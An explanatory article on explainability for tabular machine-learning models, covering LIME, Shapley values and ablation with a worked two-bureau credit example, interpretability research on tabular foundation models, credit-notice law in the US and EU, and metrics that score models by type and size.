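# Explainability metrics for models of tabular data: what they are for, how they work and how they are validated

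## Tabular models and the explanations made for them

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns. Each row is a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and each column is a feature, such as income, age or number of late payments. Another column usually holds the outcome to be predicted, such as whether the borrower repaid. A tabular model predicts the outcome for a new row from its features, based on past rows whose outcomes are known.

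Businesses hold most of their data in tables, in spreadsheets, databases and data warehouses, according to the *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis* (2024). An earlier survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Tabular Data* (2021), names finance, healthcare and criminal justice as critical fields that depend on tables. A wrong prediction in these fields can deny someone a loan or a treatment, and a model can be badly flawed even when its measured accuracy is high. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model that relies on the ID number will perform very well on test rows from the same source but fail on new patients. This fault is very hard to find in the raw data but easy to find in an explanation that ranks patient ID as the most influential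 feature.

### The model families

The simplest tabular models are linear. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve, so the output lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on one feature (is debt above 20,000?), and the branch a row ends up in determines its prediction.

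Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the rows, with a random choice of features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations of gradient boosting. A neural network stacks layers of weighted sums with a non-linear function between them, and training adjusts all the weights together in small steps.

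Tabular foundation models are the newest type. Developers train such a network once on a large collection of prediction tasks (synthetic ones, in the case of the TabPFN models), and users then apply it to their own table with no further training. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes how this works. The network receives the labelled training rows as context, together with the rows to predict, and in a single pass it approximates p(y | x, D), the probability of outcome y given the new row's features x and the whole training set D. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) contrasts it with the ordinary workflow, in which an analyst chooses a model family, fits its parameters, tunes its settings and tests it on held-out rows for every new dataset. The foundation model skips the fitting, but every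 prediction requires a pass over the whole context, and the computation grows with the square of the number of context rows.

All these families are in use side by side. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) benchmarks models ranging from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to seven foundation models. The family that predicts best has changed quickly. Tree ensembles dominated for a long time (*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, 2026). In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong contenders and that foundation models excelled on smaller datasets. A year later, *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models significantly outperformed the rest on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional model on another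 20%. They clearly lost on 42 datasets. After the analysis controlled for other properties, two conditions accounted for their weakness: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital.

*TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, claims that the company's model ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena and can handle a million rows and 6,000 features. Because Prior Labs develops TabPFN, and several contributors to *Beyond IID* declare that they work for the company, the weaknesses that both works report are stronger evidence than the rankings. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, tuned neural networks still outperform the model on grouped, temporal and large datasets.

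The trend makes predictions harder to explain. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and none of them changes when a bank loads its loan table, so there are no weights or decision tree specific to that table to inspect.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

A short decision tree is a transparent model, which means that its own structure serves as its explanation. A bank that uses one can print the tree and hand it over. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls such models explainable by design. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) makes the stronger claim that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because it represents itself perfectly.

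Transparent models become hard to understand fairly quickly as they grow. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a linear model, nobody can be expected to understand why it made a prediction, even if they can see every weight. Transparency is therefore a matter of degree, which is why some metrics try to measure explainability from a model's type and size.

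A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model that a separate method produces, and people use it when nobody can read the model itself. Some of these methods use the model's internals and so work for only one family of models. Others are model-agnostic, which means they only need to feed rows to the model and record its outputs. The drawback of that generality, as the *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis* notes, is that the explanation comes from something other than the model and may not be faithful to it.

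Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why an applicant got a high risk score, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all rows. Neither can replace the other, because a feature can matter a great deal across the whole table but not at all for a particular applicant, or the reverse.

The most common local explanation for tabular data is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME, Shapley values and ablation all produce attributions. Other forms include rules and counterfactuals. A rule states conditions that lead to a given prediction. In an example from Bodria and colleagues, education no higher than college leads to a predicted income of at most 50k. A counterfactual describes a similar row with a different prediction, such as the same person with a master's degree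 and a predicted income above 50k.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still look simple close to one row. LIME searches for a simple model g that imitates the complex model f near the row x:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here L measures how badly g imitates f, π_x gives more weight to rows near x, and Ω penalises a complicated g. That leaves a lot open. What LIME does to a table in its default implementation is more specific, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set it out for numerical features:

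1. LIME cuts the range of each feature into bins, four by default, so that each bin holds about the same number of training rows.
2. It generates artificial rows. For every feature it picks a bin at random and then draws a value inside that bin. It also marks the feature with a 1 if the value fell into the same bin as the applicant's own value, and with a 0 if it did not.
3. It runs the model on every artificial row and gives the row the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features marked 0. The number ν, the bandwidth, controls how fast the weight falls as rows become less like the applicant.
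4. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's outputs from the marks. The coefficients are the explanation.

Because of the binning, a LIME explanation refers to ranges of values. A loan officer, for example, would read that an income between 1,800 and 2,400 lowers the risk, whereas other methods would report only that income matters.

Garreau and von Luxburg then derived the values that LIME's coefficients converge to when it draws many rows, and checked the results by experiment. For a linear model, the coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that the model does not use get zero, apart from sampling noise. A method that failed these basic requirements would be hard to trust on more complex models. For trees and other models that divide the data into regions, the derivation shows that LIME can produce misleading artefacts. The explanation also depends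 only on which bins the applicant falls into, so it stays constant inside a bin and can change completely at the edge. For some bandwidths, a feature's coefficient is zero even though the feature affects the prediction.

LIME is appealing partly because it is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues used it with 5,000 artificial rows to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. A foundation model, however, has to process each artificial row against its context, though the TabPFN-3.5 software can store its computations on the training rows and reuse them.

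### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. When it is used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline. The baseline is a set of reference values that replace features when the calculation "removes" them, which is necessary because most models cannot take a row with missing values. Zeros and column averages are common baselines.

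Start from the baseline row and switch the features, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each switch changes the output by some amount, and that amount is the feature's contribution in this particular order. A different order may give different contributions, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. Written as a sum over subsets, for feature i out of a set N of d features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

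The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The bracket is the change in that output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of the features (see the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

Shapley values are attractive because a theorem shows that they are the only way to divide the payoff of a game v that has all of the following properties: the shares add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. Lundberg and Lee based their method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a closely related theorem and argued that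 any other kind of attribution lacks some property that users want.

The uniqueness result holds only for a given v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that researchers had defined v in several ways, that the results differ widely, and that some definitions can credit a feature the model never uses. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification. To define v, one can fix a single baseline row, average over many rows, or average only over rows that agree with the features already present. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed the single baseline row, called it Baseline Shapley, and supported it with a separate uniqueness result. The formula above uses this version, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) points to its use in explaining adverse credit decisions.

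Even then, the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the model f = x₁x₂ and the row (1,1). Against the baseline (0,0), each feature gets half the credit. Against the baseline (1,0), the second feature gets all of it, because the first has not changed. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2^d subsets of its d features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Software therefore samples feature orders or subsets. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting under which a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values. For tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

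### Ablation

Ablation is much simpler. Take the applicant's row, replace one feature by its baseline value, leave everything else alone, and record how far the prediction falls:

$$a_i=f(x)-f(x\ \text{with}\ x_i\ \text{set to its baseline value})$$

Ablation removes one feature at a time and restores it before removing the next, so d features take d + 1 runs of the model. In the notation of the Shapley formula, the ablation score a_i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is what feature i adds when it comes last. Ablation uses only this term, while the Shapley value averages what the feature adds over every position in the order.

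For a linear model the position makes no difference, and both methods give the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline.

All these numbers describe a model, not the world behind the table, which is easy to forget when the columns have names like "alcohol consumption". In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to identify people with a past heart attack among 1,500 UK Biobank participants, with similar accuracy. They then ran LIME for one person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack under logistic regression and a support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes by a boundary), but against it under the decision tree and the boosted trees.

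### The two-bureau example

A credit model small enough to work out by hand shows how far two reasonable methods can part ways on the same model. It has three features, each 0 or 1:

- A = 1 if credit bureau 1 has recorded a late payment
- B = 1 if credit bureau 2 has recorded the same late payment
- C = 1 if the applicant has high debt

The risk score is

$$s=3\cdot\max(A,B)+C$$

so a late payment adds three points if at least one bureau reports it, and high debt adds one. The baseline is all zeros, an applicant with a clean record, whose score is 0. The applicant in question is (1,1,1), with both records and high debt, and scores s = 3 + 1 = 4.

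For the Shapley values, switch the features from 0 to 1 in each of the six possible orders and note what each one adds:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1** |

Whichever late-payment record comes first adds all three points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1.5. The subset formula gives the same value. For A, the empty set and the set {C} have weights 1/3 and 1/6, and A adds 3 to each. It adds 0 to {B} and to {B, C}. The total is 3 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 1.5.

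For ablation, start from the applicant's actual row and set one feature at a time to 0:

- without A: s(0,1,1) = 3 + 1 = 4, a fall of 0
- without B: s(1,0,1) = 3 + 1 = 4, a fall of 0
- without C: s(1,1,0) = 3 + 0 = 3, a fall of 1

The Shapley explanation is (1.5, 1.5, 1) and the ablation explanation is (0, 0, 1). Both are calculated correctly, but they differ because either late-payment record is enough to add three points to the score. Ablation removes only one feature at a time, so the other record keeps the score at 4 and ablation gives each record 0. Removing both would lower the score to 1. The Shapley calculation includes orders in which one record is added while the other is still absent, and in those orders it adds the full three points. The two methods agree on high debt (C) because no other feature can substitute for it.

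LIME can give either answer depending on its bandwidth, ν, so the user who sets the bandwidth is choosing between the two explanations, probably without knowing it. Suppose that LIME samples all eight combinations of the three features equally often, without binning. Its coefficients for A and B are then both 3w/(1 + w), where w = exp(−1/2ν²), and its coefficient for C is 1. A very wide bandwidth brings w close to 1 and gives (1.5, 1.5, 1). A very narrow one brings w close to 0 and gives (0, 0, 1), because rows in which both records are missing get almost no weight. At ν = 1 the result is about (1.13, 1.13, 1).

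Both explanations can be misread. From (0, 0, 1) an applicant might conclude that the late payment did not matter, when it accounts for 3 of the 4 points. From (1.5, 1.5, 1) she might conclude that getting bureau 1 to delete its record would lower her score by 1.5, when it would not change her score. Changing A moves the score by either 3 or 0, depending on B. The Shapley values do add up to the 4 points that separate her from the baseline, while the ablation values add up to only 1 and leave 3 points unattributed.

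Both methods also depend on the model's output for rows in which only one of A and B is 1, which a real table would seldom contain because A and B record the same event. Salih and colleagues raise this problem for Shapley values on correlated medical features, where filling in the missing values independently produces unrealistic patients.

Lundberg and Lee gave 52 crowd workers a puzzle of nearly this form, about three men whose joint profit depended on the highest score any of them got in a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and earned $5, and the workers had to divide the credit. In this and a similar task, people's answers agreed with the Shapley values much better than with the two other methods tested, one of which was LIME. This is some support for 1.5 and 1.5, though how to share a prize fairly among three men is a different question from which record an applicant should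 dispute.

The model can be written in full on one line, yet two explanations of it disagree about two of its three features. Which explanation is better, and how would one know?

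## What explaining a tabular model is meant to achieve

People want explanations of tabular models for at least six purposes. Each purpose implies its own test of success, and the same explanation can pass one test and fail another. Whether (1.5, 1.5, 1) or (0, 0, 1) better explains the applicant's score therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose the lender in the two-bureau example refuses anyone who scores 2 or more. The applicant scores 4, so she gets no loan.

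### Six purposes and their tests

Developers use explanations to find errors. The model that relied on patient ID is a typical case. An explanation of that model succeeds if it points to a real fault and fixing the fault improves predictions for new patients. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an inaccurate explanation can hide the source of an error and lead developers to the wrong fix. Faults also occur in individual rows of data. If a clerk records a defaulted loan as repaid, no feature attribution will identify the bad row.

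An auditor wants to know whether a model discriminates, for example by race or sex. Even if the table has no column for either, other features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry much of the same information. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can serve as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An explanation succeeds if it leads the auditor to the right verdict on whether decisions depend on the protected trait or on a proxy for it. Ablation can fail this test. If A and B in the two-bureau model were columns that both tracked ethnicity closely, ablation would give each of them 0 for an applicant with both, and the model would appear not to discriminate even though it adds three points for ethnicity.

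An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why. A good list of reasons names features that drove the score and omits none of the main ones. A lender using ablation would cite only high debt and leave out the late payment. The Shapley values rank both late-payment records above debt, which is much closer to the truth.

She may care more about what to change. Such advice, called recourse, succeeds if she can carry it out and the model then approves her. Ablation looks better by this standard, because it correctly shows that getting one bureau to delete its record achieves nothing. But neither list shows that she needs to clear both records, which would bring her down to 1. Paying off her debt would leave her at 3, still refused. A counterfactual would identify the change she needs directly, though the advice is only reliable if the lender does not replace the model before she applies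 again.

One purpose of an explanation is to help professionals decide whether to accept a model's prediction. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a clinician uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation helps, clinicians who see it should accept more of the model's correct predictions, or reject more of its wrong ones, than clinicians who see only the prediction. Testing this requires measuring clinicians' decisions, because their satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that it improved those decisions.

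Finally, researchers fit models to learn about the world, for instance about what causes heart attacks. Their conclusions have to be tested outside the model, with new data or an experiment. Even an accurate explanation of a model can lead to a false conclusion, since the model may have learned a pattern peculiar to its training data. For example, LIME's explanations of the four heart-attack models that Salih and colleagues compared disagree about alcohol. Even if LIME described all four correctly, the models cannot all be right about alcohol's effect.

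### Behaviour, structure and internal computation

People often give "understanding how the model works" as a further aim, which can mean three things. It can mean knowing how the model's outputs respond to its inputs. It can mean following the model's structure, such as the branches of a printed decision tree. For a neural network, it can also mean knowing what the layers compute between input and output, which nobody can learn by printing out millions of parameters.

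These come apart even in a tiny model. Compare the two-bureau score with another formula:

$$s=3\cdot\max(A,B)+C \qquad\qquad s'=3\,(A+B-AB)+C$$

Both formulas give the same score for each of the eight possible applicants. LIME, Shapley values and ablation use only those scores, so they must return the same explanation for both formulas. If the bureaus then start to report a payment that was only a few days late as 0.5, the formulas can lead to different decisions. An applicant with A = B = 0.5 and no high debt scores 1.5 under the first formula, so the lender approves, but 2.25 under the second, so the lender refuses. Someone could have predicted this from the formulas, but not from explanations of the eight original applicants alone.

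To describe how far a person can follow a model's structure, Zachary Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and the *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis* gives later versions of them, taken from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues:

- Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model and reason through it. The two-bureau model qualifies, and so does a single weighted sum with a few features. A rule list with too many rules does not.
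- Decomposability means that a person can understand every part of the model, including its inputs, parameters and calculations, without extra tools. A credit scorecard with 300 weights may be decomposable although nobody can hold it in mind. It stops being decomposable if some of its columns are obscure combinations of other columns.
- Algorithmic transparency means that a user can follow the process by which the model turns inputs into an output, and that mathematical analysis can reach all of that process.

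The term "algorithmic transparency" is easy to misread, because Lipton used it for the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks. A vendor who claims algorithmic transparency may therefore be describing either how the model computes a score or how it learned to do so, and a buyer should ask which.

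Most post-hoc methods do not reach any of these levels, because they describe only how the model behaves around one row or relative to one baseline. Even TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees only to compute the same behavioural numbers faster. A description of behaviour is enough for a refused applicant, since reasons and recourse both concern what the model does with her data. A developer who has to anticipate failures on unfamiliar rows has more reason to examine the model's internal workings.

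### Looking inside pretrained models

Tabular foundation models are the hardest to explain because their parameters were fixed before the user's table existed. Researchers therefore study activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as a table passes through its layers.

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN v2 tables generated by the formula z = a·b + c. They then trained small models, called probes, to predict chosen quantities from the network's activations. A linear probe recovered the product a·b from the middle layers, as one would expect if the network multiplies before adding. Another recovered the final answer at layer 5, although the network's own output stage produced the right answer only from about layer 8.

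Their attempt to recover the coefficients of linear formulas went less well. When they pooled activations from separate tables, each with its own coefficients, the probes failed, which suggests that the network encodes coefficients differently for each table. When they merged the tables into one and added a column marking which coefficients applied, the probes succeeded, but the researchers suspect that these probes detected the sub-table rather than the coefficients. If the encoding does differ between tables, a bank cannot reuse a probe from one loan table on another.

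A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Finding out what the network uses requires intervening in it. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) disabled individual attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, the components that let the network's representation of some columns draw on others. On a table generated by a·b + c, disabling one head in the first layer had about five times the effect of disabling either of the other heads at any layer. The same head mattered most on a second table, whose outcome was the square of the sum of 50 features, but there its effect peaked near the end of the network.

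A different head concentrated its attention just as narrowly in the first layer, but disabling it there changed almost nothing. Attention maps are therefore weak evidence of what a network's prediction depends on. The researchers also tried to steer predictions by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which has worked in language models, but this barely improved predictions on new rows. They used only two synthetic tables and warn against generalising from them.

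Other researchers have looked for causal structure, which bears on the aim of learning about the world. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to read a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, from the output of TabPFN's first four layers. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) tested TabPFN v2 on two kinds of random causal model, 300 of each, with 5 to 12 variables. Causal structure appeared abruptly in the attention weights at layer 4, spread over several heads, and no single head revealed it. But developers train TabPFN on synthetic tables generated from causal models, so success on similar tables is weak evidence about hospital records, where nobody knows the true graph.

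Another way to explain a foundation model's predictions is to trace them to the training rows in its context. The direct method is to delete one row, run the model again and record how much worse or better the prediction becomes. With thousands of rows, this takes thousands of runs. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) approximates the result with a single run. It fits a linear model to the foundation model's internal representations of the rows, then uses a formula to calculate how much each row matters to that linear model.

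On 38 datasets, the resulting scores had an average rank correlation with the effect of actually deleting rows of 0.79 for one foundation model (TabDPT) and 0.67 for another (TabICLv2), and the calculation took under three seconds on average. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, a corrupted row scored higher than a clean one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is useful to a developer looking for the clerk's mistake. It is less useful for explaining a new prediction, because these scores measure how much a row affects the prediction of its own label. When the researchers scored rows by their influence on other rows' predictions, the correlation for TabICLv2 fell to 0.33. A refused applicant would also learn little from a list of other borrowers.

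### Legal duties to explain

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before foundation models existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender who refuses an application to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the relevant section of the rule, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues.

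Under the official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the duty requires accuracy about the model's behaviour but very little understanding of the model. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short.

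The interpretation also describes acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. This method is an attribution with a baseline, and when a score is a plain sum of points per factor, the shortfalls equal both the Shapley values and the ablation scores measured against those averages. The method does not work for the two-bureau model, because neither late-payment record has points of its own. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results. One bank has proposed ranking reasons by Baseline Shapley, a proposal that Shanklin and colleagues examine.

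In a 2023 circular on AI and complex credit models, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately identify the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms. Lenders must still give notice, and the reasons they give must still be accurate.

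In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The changes it describes on its page *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination, and the page still lists notification of adverse action among the rule's subjects. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026 while a lawsuit against it was pending, according to the National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another lawsuit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

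The amendment matters more for auditors. Regulation B used to refer to an "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others, and auditors could look for such effects by comparing outcomes between groups. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the new wording covers neutral criteria only if they function as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. An attribution can show that a model relies on rent records, but not whether anyone intended them to serve as such a proxy.

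Colorado has added its own duties, which take effect on 1 January 2027, though a federal court order temporarily restricts their enforcement. A business must give the consumer further disclosures within 30 days of an adverse automated decision. The consumer can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision. A federal notice can count towards the disclosures if it also meets the state's requirements (National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

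In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means for credit scoring (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might meet this requirement, but giving her a complex formula would not. The court required the company to submit any information it claimed was a trade secret to the authority or court responsible for balancing the interests involved.

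In the two-bureau case, a lender could meet this standard by telling the applicant that removing only one of the late-payment records would have left her score at 4, while removing both would have lowered it to 1. A US notice can comply with the law without this statement.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, but the date the right takes effect for it is open to dispute. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for both Article 86 and the high-risk duties. An amendment moved the duties for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different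 chapter from those duties but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already applies, while a lender could argue that it does not apply until December 2027.

### Doubts about the aims

Lipton complained that people who call for interpretability want different things and use the word for different properties. He also criticized calling linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable, since a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform comparably, and those features can be as hard to understand as a network. Stating the aim each time, as Lipton recommends, addresses the confusion. It is still difficult to use a single explainability score, because which of the two-bureau applicant's lists ranks higher depends on whether she wants reasons or advice.

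Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified confidence in a model or freedom from discrimination, and that they can often get these without it. This is true in many cases. A hospital can check a model's reliability by testing it on patients from elsewhere, and an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups.

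But a test catches only the faults it covers. An explanation would reveal the patient-ID fault, which an ordinary test would miss. Accuracy figures also cannot replace the reasons that a refused applicant is legally entitled to.

The *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis* reports another objection, from Brożek and colleagues, that the human mind is much more of a black box than any algorithm, so explainability should not take priority over good decisions. Credit law already requires reasons whether a person or a model makes the decision. When a loan officer decides by judgement, Regulation B requires reasons that relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed. The officer's account may be inaccurate, and a model is easier to test because one can run it again with a changed row.

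*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) argues that researchers keep proposing explanation methods without stating what the methods are for. It also questions the goal of building trust. Trust is a poor measure of success because a persuasive explanation of a bad model would also increase it. The *Literature Review* similarly points out that a faulty model remains untrustworthy even to someone who understands it completely, while people trust smart TVs they do not understand at all.

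Shanklin and colleagues partly defend the field. They argue that many uses of explanations share a requirement of faithfulness, which means that an explanation must accurately represent what the model does for a given input. They concede that this requirement is incompletely specified and that existing measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the setting can justify some of the choices needed to complete the specification, as the rules on credit notices do, but they find that some choices remain open even there.

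## Measuring explainability by the type and size of the model

A model-type metric scores the model itself rather than its explanations. This avoids relying on measures of faithfulness, which can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The metric takes the model's class, size or form and returns a rank or a number, so a bank could compute it before anyone has produced an explanation. Some of these metrics only assign a fixed score to each algorithm, while others have a substantial mathematical basis, and they often disagree with one another.

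### Rankings by class

Introductions to the field often include a chart with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, both without units. Linear regression sits at the explainable end and deep neural networks at the accurate end. A line or curve through the model classes in between suggests that a user can gain one quality only by giving up the other. According to Brdnik and Heričko, in *Prospects of Explainability in the Hugging Face Hub Landscape*, researchers accepted this ordering for years and made little attempt to check it.

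Herm and colleagues published the first check with users in 2023. End users rated the explainability of five classes of model on two healthcare datasets, without any post-hoc explanations. They rated decision trees and random forests as highly explainable, linear regression and support vector machines as mediocre, and deep networks as not explainable. Linear regression therefore ranked below random forests, although it is the top class on the chart. Since nobody reads the hundreds of trees in a typical forest, the ratings probably reflect how readable a single tree looks.

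Herm and colleagues titled their paper *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, but Brdnik and Heričko used its results to sort the public models on Hugging Face, a large online repository, into three tiers of explainability. They could assign 414,304 of the 685,321 models listed in May 2024 to a class. All but 100 of these were deep networks, which they placed in the tier with no explainability. Of the rest, they placed 66 in the mediocre tier and 34 in the high tier.

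The study sorted models by keywords in their names and tags. A manual check of 482 models agreed well with this sorting, though some models were mislabeled as support vector machines because a random string in their name contained "svm". The keyword list has no entry for logistic regression or boosted trees, so the study didn't score two of the most common kinds of tabular model. Hugging Face also hosts mostly language models, as Brdnik and Heričko acknowledge, so the count is weak evidence about the models that banks and hospitals use.

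Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, in *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, turned the ranking into a number. Their software gives a tabular model a trust score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and explainability is one of its four parts. It combines these metrics:

- Algorithm class is a fixed score for each type of algorithm.
- Correlated features is based on the share of columns with a correlation of at least 95%, because high correlation can distort most explanations.
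- Feature relevance is based on the share of columns with a relevance of 3% or less. The fewer such columns, the better the score.
- Model size is based on the number of parameters, although the paper lists only the training data as this metric's input, and nobody could count a network's parameters from that.

Huertas Celdran and colleagues do not list the score for any algorithm class in the paper. They justify the scores only by calling them "inspired by the literature" and refer readers to a web application for the settings. Users can change both the scores and the weights. The researchers offer this as a remedy for arbitrary choices, but two published scores are therefore comparable only if both used the same settings.

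Their demonstration compared two support vector machines that detect cyberattacks from 74 features. The models had accuracies of 0.85 and 0.87, and both scored 2.0 for explainability. This shows that the software runs, but two models of the same class with the same number of columns could hardly have scored differently.

A more basic flaw of scores by class is that they depend on how the model is written. In the two-bureau example, high debt alone cannot reach the lender's cut-off of 2, so the lender refuses exactly those applicants who have at least one late-payment record. A linear classifier can express this rule as "refuse if A + B ≥ 1", and a decision tree can express it by testing A and then B. Both make the same decision about every applicant, but the linear classifier ranks higher on the familiar chart and the tree ranks higher in Herm's tiers.

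### Counting the parts

One can instead compare models of the same class by their size. This is usually the number of non-zero coefficients for a linear model, the depth or number of leaves for a tree, and the number and length of the rules for a rule-based model.

A decision tree's depth measures the effort of understanding a single decision, while its number of leaves measures the effort of checking the whole tree. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. An applicant has to follow at most ten tests to see why she was refused, but an auditor has to read all 1,024 leaves.

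Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, built a full score from such counts. The length of a rule is the number of conditions in it, and the model's size, Int, is the total length of its rules. Their score for an algorithm averages three terms:

$$I=\frac13\left(1-\frac{L(g)}{L(h)}\right)+\frac13\cdot\frac{2\,|R\cap R'|}{|R|+|R'|}+\frac13\cdot\frac{\min_k \mathrm{Int}_k}{\mathrm{Int}}$$

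The first term, accuracy, compares the model's error L(g) with the error L(h) of a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the average outcome. The second term, stability, measures how many rules two sets share, where the algorithm learns one set, R, from half of the training data and the other, R′, from the other half. The third term, simplicity, compares the size of the smallest model being evaluated with the size of this one. The three terms have equal weights, which an analyst can change.

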